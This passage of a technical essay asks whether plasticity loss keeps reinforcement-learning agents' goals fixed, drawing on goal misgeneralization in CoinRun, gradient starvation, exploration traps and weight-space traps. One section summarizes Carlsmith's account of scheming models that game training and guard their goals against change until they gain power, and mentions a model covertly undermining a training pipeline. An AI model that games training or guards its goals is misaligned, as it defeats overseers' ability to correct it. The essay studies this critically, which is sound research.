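The other explanation Brown and Young mention is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which frequent features reduce the gradient for rare ones, so the network learns the rare ones more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea for classifiers.

The standard loss for a classifier with two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, a number that is large when the network is confident and right. The size of the gradient with respect to m is

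1 / (1 + e^m)

At m = 0 this value is 0.5. If one easy feature alone raises the margin to 5, the value falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Other features that could have helped with this example then get almost no training signal from it, because the network already classifies it correctly.

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, the classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift leaves a narrow gap between the classes, and the network separates them almost entirely by their horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies did not change this.

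The paper also proves a result for a simplified case with two features. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature in the training data, and z₂* the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights, and two features whose learning is coupled. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. It compares the responses at the end.

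An experiment with colored digits distinguishes starvation from an inability to learn. Networks had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The digit's color matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training, but only 10 percent of the time in the test images. A normally trained network classified 23.7 percent of the test images correctly. A network trained on gray images, where only shape was available, reached 73.0 percent, close to the 75 percent maximum that noise in the labels allowed.

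The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming too confident based on color alone, so the gradient for shape does not vanish. Accuracy rose to 68.4 percent. The network still learned about color, but it also learned about shape. When only color was left in the images, it did as badly as the normally trained network.

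All these networks started from random weights, so they had lost no plasticity. They failed to learn one feature because they could already get the reward using another. The proof doesn't cover Brown and Young's agents, which learn in stages and with PPO, but something similar happens in the projection model. When a fresh agent starts training on the black cross, the gradient for black is 0.25. For an agent that has already trained on the red cross, it is about 0.05, because that agent already goes to the black cross 88 percent of the time. If the second goal were a black ring, the gradient for black would again be 0.25. A network that had lost plasticity could have trouble learning the ring as well.

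Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. If a light has come to predict food and the experimenter then adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, the strength of each cue changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

where λ is the strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α_i and β are learning rates that depend on the cue and the outcome. As *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains, a cue that already predicts the outcome lowers the prediction error, which leaves less for the other cues to gain. The term in parentheses has the same form as the shortfall 1/τ − v in Brown and Young's model, and they note the resemblance themselves. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the same animal would learn about the tone normally if the tone came without the light. Blocking is therefore not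 evidence that the animal has become worse at learning.

### When keeping the old goal costs nothing

The persistence of an early goal is weak evidence of lock-in if later training gave the agent no reason to drop that goal. Brown and Young's analysis of the three effects uses agents trained in two stages without distractors. The old object was never in the maze during the second stage, so the agent lost nothing by continuing to value it, and the training did not test whether the goal was locked in.

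The model also predicts what would happen if the old object were present. Take the agent that has trained on the red cross, with cross and red both at 2. In the second stage, each maze contains a black cross, which earns the reward, and a red cross, which does not. At first the agent goes to the red cross 87 percent of the time. Apart from a common factor, each training step now changes the values as follows:

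- black rises by 1 − P(black cross)
- red falls by P(red cross)
- cross rises by P(neither)

At the start, the sizes of these changes are 0.88 for black, 0.87 for red and 0.02 for cross. Red loses value almost as fast as black gains it, and the shared cross feature hardly changes because it can't help the agent tell the two objects apart. If training continues until the agent chooses the black cross 98 percent of the time, the values end at about 2.3 for cross, −1.0 for red and 3.3 for black. The agent now values the black cross at 5.6 and the red cross at 1.3, so its preference has reversed, although the learner is the same as before.

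Brown and Young trained some agents with distractors and some without. When they fitted their model only to the agents without distractors, it still predicted the choices of the agents with distractors far better than treating every outcome as equally likely (a loss of 0.154 against 0.366). This supports the way the model handles distractors in general, but does not directly test whether an old goal can be reversed.

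If real agents behave like the model, developers could remove much of an old preference by including the old object in the new training as an unrewarded alternative. If the preference survived even that, plasticity loss would be a more plausible explanation. To distinguish it from other causes, researchers would need to run a further test in which they restore plasticity before the second stage.

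### One seed and one network

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single random seed, but the seed can strongly affect what an agent comes to prefer. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. The agents differed only in their seed, which changed the starting weights and the training mazes. When the agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. Most could still find their way around the maze.

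The difference came mostly from how the agents detected yellow. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, which the network receives in separate channels. Agents that relied on the green channel apparently went for the green line, while those that relied on the red channel went for the gem. An observer could easily have mistaken the first group's choice for a preference for shape. A rarer difference appeared among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

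A single agent that still seeks blue after training on a red cross is therefore weak evidence, since another seed might have given a different result. The averages are more reliable. Brown and Young argue that testing many combinations of goals partly makes up for the missing seeds, because it repeats the same comparison with different colors and shapes. Their argument is reasonable for the three general effects, but less so for how strongly any particular feature persists.

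Brown and Young's results also come from one convolutional network, one algorithm and one type of maze. Shapes may be more salient than colors only in that network. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects with a color and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals. They suggest that much longer training might make earlier values matter less. Their model would not predict this, because its gradient is zero once the agent has reached the target.

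No agent went through more than two stages. Abbas and colleagues saw Atari agents deteriorate over repeated visits to a sequence of games, with 20 million frames per visit. Two stages of 3 million steps may be too short for plasticity loss to have much effect on a maze agent's goals, and a longer sequence could give a different result.

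## Goals that stay fixed in a network that can still learn

Brown and Young's maze agents may have kept old preferences because the new training never penalized those preferences. If so, their goals persisted for a reason unrelated to plasticity loss. A goal could also persist because the agent's own behavior limits what it learns from, or because the agent deliberately protects the goal. Restoring plasticity would not remove any of these causes.

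### When two goals earn the same reward

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Touching the coin ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

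They then tested the agents in levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This goal misgeneralization was consistent across ten random seeds.

More training on the same levels would have given the agents no reason to change. Let R_coin be the actual reward and R_end an imaginary reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels, every episode τ earns the same under both:

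R_coin(τ) = R_end(τ)

The average reward J is then the same for any weights θ the network might have, and so is its gradient:

∇J_coin(θ) = ∇J_end(θ)

Rewarding the agent for reaching the coin therefore trained it in the same way as rewarding it for reaching the end of the level, so the reward could not favor one goal over the other. The agent's goal depended on which one the network and the algorithm learned more easily. Langosco and colleagues think running right was easier.

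Two parts of the same agent even learned different substitutes for the coin, "move right" and "move to the wall", which both fit the training reward. One part of the network chose actions and the other estimated values, and both used the same image-processing layers. The value estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, although its value estimate had peaked just before the wall.

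### Replications and varied coin positions

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with another algorithm and ten seeds. Its agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit it only by accident.

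Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that only moved right, with random jumps. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. These results are not directly comparable with those of the original experiment, which used a different baseline.

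Langosco and colleagues also found that placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels from the start made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and that a larger share helped further. The agents had little incentive to follow the coins. If an agent that runs to the end still gets 59 percent of randomly placed coins, it loses at most about 0.8 percent of its reward (0.02 × 0.41) by ignoring coins in 2 percent of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere in a level.

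Small incentives aren't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the top right corner, the agents still relied on location unless that region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse results in only a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

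average loss ≤ α

If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on what the network tends to learn.

The experiments used PPO in three small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of the worlds, agents learned the wrong goal unless that share was around 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough, and substantially longer training made the agents slightly more robust.

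Abdel Sadek and colleagues then kept PPO but trained more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method taught the intended goal when 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced version remained robust in all three worlds when it could calculate the best possible score exactly, even if only one original level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests.

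### Retraining an agent that runs past the coin

Those experiments varied the levels from the beginning of training, so they don't show that an agent that has already learned to run to the end of the level can change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues come closer to testing this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm that some of them developed at the company Aligned AI. After training with the coin at the end of the level, their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin moved elsewhere. ACE then proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end, and a person could indicate which was right.

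After another 100,000 steps of training on ACE's estimate of the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of new levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. It also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, 2,000 times the length of this extra training. A version that pursued both possible rewards, without human help, got the coin in 65.42 percent of new levels.

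The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the rest of the ACE procedure, and the agent still missed many coins. But the comparison suggests that running to the end was not hard to unlearn once the training reward distinguished between the two goals.

Restoring plasticity without changing the levels would not have had this effect. After a plasticity injection, for example, the gradients for the two goals would still be identical. The original experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that extra plasticity would help. Each of its ten runs began with a freshly initialized network, which had had no chance to lose plasticity, and the agents still learned to run to the end. Further training might make an agent's goal drift, but the reward would not direct that drift toward the coin.

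### Behavior that selects its own training data

Sometimes the environment offers a better reward that the agent never encounters. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a reinforcement learner influences its own training examples, which can trap it at a local maximum, a policy that no small change would improve.

Some discussions of deceptive AI use this to argue that early goals tend to last. Suppose an agent has learned to seek apples because it was rewarded for eating them. Most of its later rewards will also come from apples and strengthen the same behavior. Training will then make it better at seeking apples but is unlikely to give it an unrelated goal, even one that would earn more reward. The argument allows for exceptions, such as an apple that makes the agent violently ill.

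Avoidance can sustain itself in the same way. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) gives the example of someone who touches a hot stove, concludes that all stoves are hot, and never goes near one again. That person never has the experience that would correct the belief.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that such a loop can trap even a very simple learner. It has one decision to make, over and over, and stores one number θ(a) for each action a. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities π(a). In one of the methods they studied, natural policy gradient, the learner picks an action, receives the reward r(a), and changes only that action's number:

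θ(a) ← θ(a) + η r(a) / π(a)

where η is the learning rate. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have earned more.

Suppose an apple earns 0.8 and a pear earns 1, both numbers start at zero, and η is 1. The table shows what happens if the agent happens to choose apples first:

| Apples chosen so far | Chance that the next choice is an apple |
|---|---|
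| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 99% |

Multiplying these chances and all the later ones gives about a 36 percent chance that the agent never tries a pear, however long it trains. Mei and colleagues call this a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating.

The agent has not become worse at learning. If it tried one pear after four apples, the pear's number would rise from 0 to about 71 while the apple's stayed at 4.2, which would reverse its preference. The agent also has no hidden units that could become dormant, so there is no lost plasticity to restore.

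This trap depends on the update rule. In the standard policy gradient method, the change to the chosen action's number is multiplied by 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing that action, so the change shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way never settles permanently on a single action. If it chooses only apples for t trials, its chance of choosing something else falls no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will keep returning to other actions. In the table, by contrast, the chances of choosing a pear shrink so quickly (50, 17, 7, 3 percent and so on) that they add up to less than one.

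The paper also proves that the agent's probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, but only in the limit of endless training and for a single repeated decision in which no two actions have the same average reward. An agent that has to cross a maze to find its first pear could need far more training than is realistic.

A baseline can also break the loop. A baseline is a reference value subtracted from each reward before the agent learns from it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that a low baseline makes an agent more likely to repeat its earlier choices, while a high one makes it "second-guess itself". *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the agent's expected reward as the baseline can guarantee that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

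In the example, the expected reward before the first choice is 0.9, so choosing an apple worth 0.8 counts as −0.1 and becomes less likely. PPO normally uses such a baseline too, so the simple trap is less of a concern for PPO agents, although they still can't learn about a reward they never reach.

### Breaking the loop

The main objection to the apple argument is that developers control how the agent explores and what earns a reward. If they make the agent choose at random in 10 percent of trials, it will try a pear on average at least once every 20 trials. More exploration also helped Lehnert and colleagues' successor-feature agent adapt to distant goals.

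Changing the reward may not change an agent's preferences. If apples stop earning a reward, r(a) is zero, and the update rule in the example leaves the agent's preference for apples unchanged. The preference weakens only if there is a penalty, such as illness from eating an apple, or a baseline that still reflects the earlier reward. A new reward for pears has no effect until the agent tries one.

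These objections show that an early goal need not sustain itself, but it may still often do so if the alternative is hard to find and developers don't help the agent find it.

Adding plasticity did not help the Assault agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, probably because the agent lacked experience that added plasticity can't supply. An agent that never reaches a newly rewarded object would also lack the experience it needs to learn about the reward.

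### Acting to preserve a goal

An AI system that understands its own training might try to keep that training from changing its goal. In his report on scheming, Carlsmith considers a model that knows it is in training and has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. Such a model might earn as much reward as it can so that its goal survives until it has more power, a strategy Carlsmith calls training-gaming.

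The strategy makes sense for the model only if training-gaming protects its goal. Carlsmith calls this assumption the goal-guarding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model that seeks reward during training will end up with goals it would now want a future system to promote, and this would be less true if it did not seek reward. The model must also expect that a system with those goals will later gain enough power to make the strategy worthwhile.

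An extreme version, the crystallization hypothesis, holds that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. The argument assumes that a model consists of a goal and an engine for achieving goals. A training-gaming model already uses the engine to get reward, as a means to its own ends. Using the engine for anything else would lower the reward, so training can only improve the engine.

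Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities are so easy to separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. All that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good brick-stacking. According to the crystallization hypothesis, as long as the altruist stacks bricks as well as possible, the machine will improve that skill and leave the altruism alone. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the altruist would come to love good brick-stacking and be revolted by badly placed bricks. If a model's goals and skills depend on the same habits and impulses, training that improves its skills will probably affect its goals too.

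His next doubt, which he credits to Katja Grace, is that many different goals would lead a model to behave identically in training. A model that wants to make paperclips after training has the same reason to earn reward now as one that wants to make staples. Changing the first model into the second would not lower its reward, so the reward neither encourages the change nor prevents it. The goal could "float around" among all those that motivate training-gaming. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, but here it makes the goal less secure.

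A schemer also has to reason about its training and look for chances to defect. A model whose goal was the reward, or the task that earns it, could avoid that extra effort and might score slightly higher. Training might then gradually turn the schemer into such a model.

The looser version of the hypothesis allows goals to change somewhat, but less than they would have without training-gaming. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a model would tolerate some change. A model that wants paperclips might accept becoming one that wants blue paperclips, since blue paperclips are still paperclips. But he is unsure how large the changes would be. If training puts strong pressure on every detail that affects reward, he suspects the goal would change a lot. With weaker pressure, he can imagine much of the original goal surviving.

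Carlsmith also considers a more direct method, in which the model checks whether its goal has changed and deliberately performs badly if it has. Any change to the goal would then lower the reward, so training would avoid it. But training could also remove the check, and the check would have to detect even tiny changes. He thinks this would be hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman.

In later tests, the AI developer Anthropic found that a model could covertly undermine a training pipeline, but this does not show that a model would do so to protect its own goal.

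Goal guarding would be harder to end than the persistence in CoinRun. An agent that has learned to run to the end of the level keeps doing so when the coin is moved, so it loses reward and training can correct it. A goal-guarding agent would fetch the coin wherever it was, for as long as it believed it was in training. Developers would have to remove its reason to guard its goal, for example by keeping it from forming goals that extend beyond the episode. They could also try to observe what it does when it believes training is over, and train it on those situations. The strategy might also undermine itself, because a model that expected training to change its goal anyway would have less reason to comply.

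The model would still have a reason to guard its goal if its plasticity were restored. The goal might drift faster, but not necessarily toward what the developers want, and the model might also get better at earning reward for its own ends. Goal guarding makes most sense in a network that is still plastic, since a model that training could no longer change would not need to protect its goal.

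## When plasticity loss does hold a goal in place

Plasticity loss would keep an agent's goal from changing if the new goal depended on something the network can no longer represent and the old goal did not. More exactly, the inference is valid when four conditions hold:

1. The new goal depends on a distinction that the network's features don't make.
2. The training in question can't create or restore that distinction.
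3. The features behind the old goal survive the training, including those the agent needs to find its way around.
4. Of everything the network can still learn to do, pursuing the old goal earns the most reward.

The condition about reward matters because an agent that can't learn the new goal may still lose the old one if the new training rewards abandoning it.

### A missing feature in the maze

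Suppose a maze agent has learned to go to crosses. Its network retains only one feature of objects, c, which is 1 for a cross and 0 for anything else. Touching an object ends the episode, and the head computes the object's value as V = w·c. After the original training, w is 1.

The developers now want the agent to go to black objects. The table shows three ways they might reward it. The second column gives the w that minimizes the squared error if the agent visits both objects equally often.

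| New reward | Best w | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Black cross earns 1, red cross earns 0 | 0.5 | Goes to crosses of either color |
| Black ring earns 1, red cross earns 0 | 0 | Has no preference |
| Black ring earns 1, red cross costs 1 | −1 | Avoids crosses |

When the maze contains a rewarded black cross and an unrewarded red one, the agent can't tell them apart, so it values both at the average of 0.5. No other option gives it more reward, so it keeps going to crosses however long training lasts. The missing color feature causes this goal lock-in. In Brown and Young's projection model, where color stays learnable, the same choice reversed the agent's preference.

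Under the other two rewards, the agent loses the old goal but doesn't learn the new one. When it loses a point for crosses, it will choose a black ring over a red cross, as if it had learned the new goal. But it values red and black rings equally, so a test with one of each would show that it hasn't. (If the head also had a constant term, the agent in the middle row could learn to value everything except crosses, with the same misleading result.) Different settings of w can make the agent value, ignore or avoid crosses, but none can make it value black objects.

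A different loss of features would not hold the goal in place at all. Suppose crosses and rings have collapsed to the same features. Then

φ(cross) = φ(ring), so h(φ(cross)) = h(φ(ring)) for every head h

After the collapse, no head can make the agent prefer rings to crosses, not even a new and much larger one. For the same reason, the agent has also lost its old preference for crosses.

For a linear head, the difference in value between two objects A and B is

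V(A) − V(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B))

An agent can prefer A to B only if the two have different features, and reversing the sign of w then makes it prefer B. Missing features can therefore prevent an agent from acquiring a goal but not from giving one up.

An old goal could survive a direct penalty only if the head were stuck as well, which could happen if the policy has become almost deterministic. If an agent picks the first of two actions with probability p, the gradient of its expected reward with respect to the difference in the actions' scores is proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.999999, this gradient is about 250,000 times smaller than at p = 0.5. A preference could then survive a penalty for a long time, and measuring the dormant share or the feature rank would not reveal it.

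In their paper on teachability, Wang and colleagues describe a large-scale version of the missing feature. An agent that optimizes a narrow measure of performance might discard internal dimensions that don't affect its reward, including those it would need to represent deception, consent or harm. It would then treat corrections involving those concepts as noise, or as isolated exceptions that don't generalize. This is the best published argument for the inference. It explains why a correction might fail to teach a new goal, but leaves open whether the old goal would survive repeated corrections. Wang and colleagues did not look for discarded concepts in their small classifier experiment.

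### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

A feature that has disappeared might simply come back with more training. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that in some cases it can't. They treat every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training traces a path through this space. A lower-dimensional region M is a trap if the gradient of the loss always points along it:

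∇L(θ) ∈ T_θM for every θ in M

Here T_θM is the set of directions that stay within the region M at the point θ. Training by infinitely small steps can then never leave M. If M is flat, training by steps of ordinary size can't leave it either. Joudaki and colleagues focus mainly on traps that exist for any data, because these persist when the task changes.

They identified two kinds of flat trap. Both follow from the gradient for the weight that connects a unit u to a unit v:

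∂L/∂θ_uv = h(u) · δ(v)

where h(u) is the activation of u and δ(v) is the error signal that reaches v. If v is frozen, meaning that small changes in its input don't affect its output, then δ(v) is zero and its incoming weights never change. A dead ReLU is an example.

The other trap is cloned units. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same activation and receive the same error signal, so training changes both in the same way and they remain copies. The theorem requires only certain sums of the weights to match, so it also covers units whose individual weights differ. It holds for gradient descent with random batches, with momentum and with the optimizer Adam, as long as the optimizer starts when the cloning does. Penalizing large weights can break some of the symmetry.

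If two units become clones, a missing feature could stay missing. Suppose both units respond to crosses, and the head gives each a weight of 0.5. Together they act as a single unit with a weight of 1. In a network that had kept its plasticity, training might turn one of them into a detector for black objects. Training can't make these two different, so they will never represent both shape and color. But it can still change their head weights to −0.5 each, which makes the agent avoid crosses.

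The theorem thus confines the weights without confining the goal. Lock-in requires the further condition that

G(θ′) = G(θ) for every θ′ in M that the training can reach

and a trap of this kind may contain many different goals. If features for red and blue objects both survive, the region includes the swap of two head weights that redirects the agent. For frozen units, the theorem also assumes that they stay frozen, but new objects in the maze or changes in earlier layers might revive them.

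Joudaki and colleagues tested the cloning result by training a small network, building a wider one whose units were copies of the original's, and training it further. With ordinary gradient descent, the copies stayed identical. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, separated them, as did random noise in the gradients. In simple networks, a single step with noise one hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start the separation. Vision transformers also left the cloned state after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it. A goal that depended on the copies staying identical would persist under ordinary gradient descent but might not under the same training with dropout.

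They also looked for naturally occurring traps by training four types of network on 40 five-class image tasks in sequence. As training accuracy declined, the share of dead or duplicate units rose. In a separate task with a changing target, they trained a network on 2.5 million samples with ordinary gradient descent, and its feature rank fell while its error rose. Both trends reversed when they switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million samples.

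The proposed explanation for how networks enter these traps is also the best reason to think that they could lose features selectively. Late in training, classifiers tend toward neural collapse, in which all the examples of a class end up with nearly the same features. This helps on the current task but removes distinctions within each class. A network trained to tell crosses from rings could stop distinguishing red crosses from black ones while still telling crosses from rings, which is what the maze example requires.

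Other evidence suggests that this loss is often incomplete. The bird classifiers that relied on backgrounds still contained good information about the birds, and earlier layers often keep what the last hidden layer has dropped. Joudaki and colleagues measured accuracy, training loss, feature rank and the share of dead or duplicate units in networks that were not agents and so had no goals to measure.

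### Heavy early training

There is also evidence from reinforcement learning that early training can do lasting damage. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged body run, using SAC, an algorithm that keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it. Normally the agent makes one update per step. In the test condition, it collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued as normal. It still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

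Poor experience could have caused this, because an agent that can't run never sees the rewards for running. To check, Nikishin and colleagues gave the stored experience of an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step to a freshly initialized copy. The copy improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the first agent had been unable to learn from it.

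Their remedy was to periodically reinitialize the last layers of the network while keeping the replay buffer. In an Atari agent with five layers, resetting only the final layer every 20,000 steps raised the overall score by about a quarter. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, which more than doubled performance when SAC made 32 updates per step. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly, so the recovery depended on the retained data.

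These experiments are strong evidence that a network can fail to learn from data that a fresh network could learn from. The cause is less certain. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, related work attributes primacy bias to value estimates that diverge early on, when the agent has tried few actions, rather than to overfitting. Nikishin and colleagues also saw value estimates diverge, and in one task the estimates had not returned to a normal size after hundreds of thousands of steps.

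These experiments measured the agents' rewards but didn't test their goals, and the reward function never changed. An agent with 100 steps of experience has hardly learned to run, let alone acquired a goal it could keep, so the first experiment showed a lasting failure to become competent. The Atari result also differs from the missing-feature case. If replacing the final layer is enough to restore learning, the layers below it probably still contain the features the agent needs, or can still learn them.

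Replay buffers can preserve an old goal in another way. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that after k episodes, the latest one makes up 1/k of a buffer that keeps everything, and they prove that this episode's contribution to the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose an agent has stored 10,000 episodes in which red objects earned the reward, and the developers then switch the reward to blue objects. After 100 new episodes, about 99 percent of the episodes in the buffer are still ones in which red objects earned the reward.

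Wu and colleagues count this dilution as a cause of plasticity loss. Their remedy, sampling recent experience more often, improved learning in several algorithms. But when the goal changes, the dilution is a problem with the data. A fresh network trained on the same buffer would also learn mostly to seek red, so restoring plasticity would not help. The developers would have to relabel the old episodes with the new reward or discard them.

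### Changing the task gradually

Most experiments on plasticity loss switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abruptness matters. In one experiment, a network had to memorize random labels for images of digits, and each new task assigned new labels. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100 percent to chance level after 50 tasks.

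In the gradual version, the target for each image faded from the old label to an even spread over all labels, then sharpened into the new one. This largely preserved the network's ability to learn, with a slight loss after about 35 tasks. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when each transition took 50 steps, but a two-step transition only reduced the damage. For a text task in which the old and new targets had no natural midpoint, Liu and Mou mixed examples from both tasks and slowly increased the share of new ones, with similar results.

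Developers could change an agent's reward in the same way:

r_α = (1 − α) · r_old + α · r_new

with α rising slowly from 0 to 1. Nobody has shown that this makes a goal easier to change. Liu and Mou studied supervised learning on images and text, and measured accuracy and similar scores. Their results also suggest that benchmarks with dozens of abrupt switches may exaggerate how much plasticity a network would lose in practice, where developers might change an agent's goal only once or twice.

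Gradual change is more likely to prevent a missing feature than to replace one. Liu and Mou's mathematical explanation is that if the task changes slightly, the best nearby setting of the weights also moves slightly, and gradient descent can follow it. Their theorem assumes that each new loss function is the previous one with the weights slightly transformed:

f_t(x) = f_{t−1}(W_t x), where W_t is close to the identity matrix

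Under this assumption, a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby. If the network can no longer represent black, no such solution exists for the new goal, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether plasticity loss holds a goal in place, researchers would have to vary an agent's plasticity and its reward independently, and then test what it pursues. Maze agents that learn action values with a method such as Double DQN would suit the purpose, because plasticity injection has worked with that algorithm. The experiment could go as follows:

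1. Train many agents to go to red crosses until they have lost plasticity, for example by making many updates per step. Keep those that still reach red crosses reliably in new mazes.
2. Make two copies of each agent and inject plasticity into one, which doesn't change its goal at first.
3. Train each copy further, either with the old reward or with a reward for black crosses only. Both objects appear in every training maze, so keeping the old goal has a cost under the new reward.
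4. Supply all the training data from recorded episodes in which an agent reaches each object equally often. Label them with whichever reward applies.
5. Freeze the weights and test the agents' preferences between pairs of objects in new mazes.

Every agent learns from the same supplied data, so poor exploration can't explain a failure to learn the new goal. A freshly initialized network should also train on that data, to confirm that the new goal can be learned from it.

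The researchers must also check that the agents differ in plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* found that dormant units and feature rank are unreliable measures of this, so the researchers should instead test how well each agent's network can learn to fit targets on the maze images. Those targets should include the new reward, in case the plasticity loss is specific to certain tasks. One repair may not be enough, because *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* identifies several independent mechanisms and reports that fixing any one of them doesn't always prevent the loss.

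The effect of injecting plasticity also depends on where researchers inject it. In the Atari experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, the new head replaced the last two of five layers and received its input from the first three. If those three layers produced the same output for red and black crosses, no new head could tell the crosses apart until the earlier layers changed. Juliani and Ash injected only a new final layer into their PPO agents. In a grid world, these agents did worse than agents with no remedy under all three kinds of change they tried, which might be partly because the layer below lacked the necessary features. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers injected plasticity separately into the network that chooses actions and the one that estimates values, and concluded that plasticity loss in the value network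 was mainly responsible for slow learning. Agents with a single network don't require a choice between the two.

Let p be the share of test mazes in which an agent goes to the red cross when a black cross is also there. The effect of plasticity loss on the persistence of the goal is

(p_lost,new − p_restored,new) − (p_lost,old − p_restored,old)

where "new" and "old" refer to the reward in the further training. The second difference removes any effect that injection has on preferences when the reward stays the same. If the four shares were 0.85, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.93 (invented numbers), the effect would be 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63, and plasticity loss would account for most of the persistence.

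The researchers would also have to count how often agents reach neither object. The main possible outcomes under the new reward are:

| Agents with lost plasticity | Agents with restored plasticity | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Go to red crosses | Go to black crosses | Plasticity loss held the goal in place under this training |
| Go to black crosses | Go to black crosses | The goal could change despite the plasticity loss |
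| Reach neither | Go to black crosses | Plasticity loss blocked the new goal, and training destroyed the old one |
| Go to red crosses | Go to red crosses | Something else held the goal in place, if the checks confirm that plasticity was back and the data was adequate |
| Choose either cross equally often | Go to black crosses | Plasticity loss kept the agents from learning the color distinction, and they now pursue crosses in general |

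If the goal persists only in the agents that have lost plasticity, the researchers should repeat the training for much longer, in case those agents were only slow to change.

To test whether missing features explain the result, the researchers could freeze the features of an agent that has lost plasticity, attach a new head and train that head on the same data. If the new head learns to prefer black crosses, the features were adequate and the old head was the obstacle. If it fails but a network trained from scratch succeeds, the features lacked something the new goal needed.

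No published study combines all the parts of this experiment, but several contain some of them:

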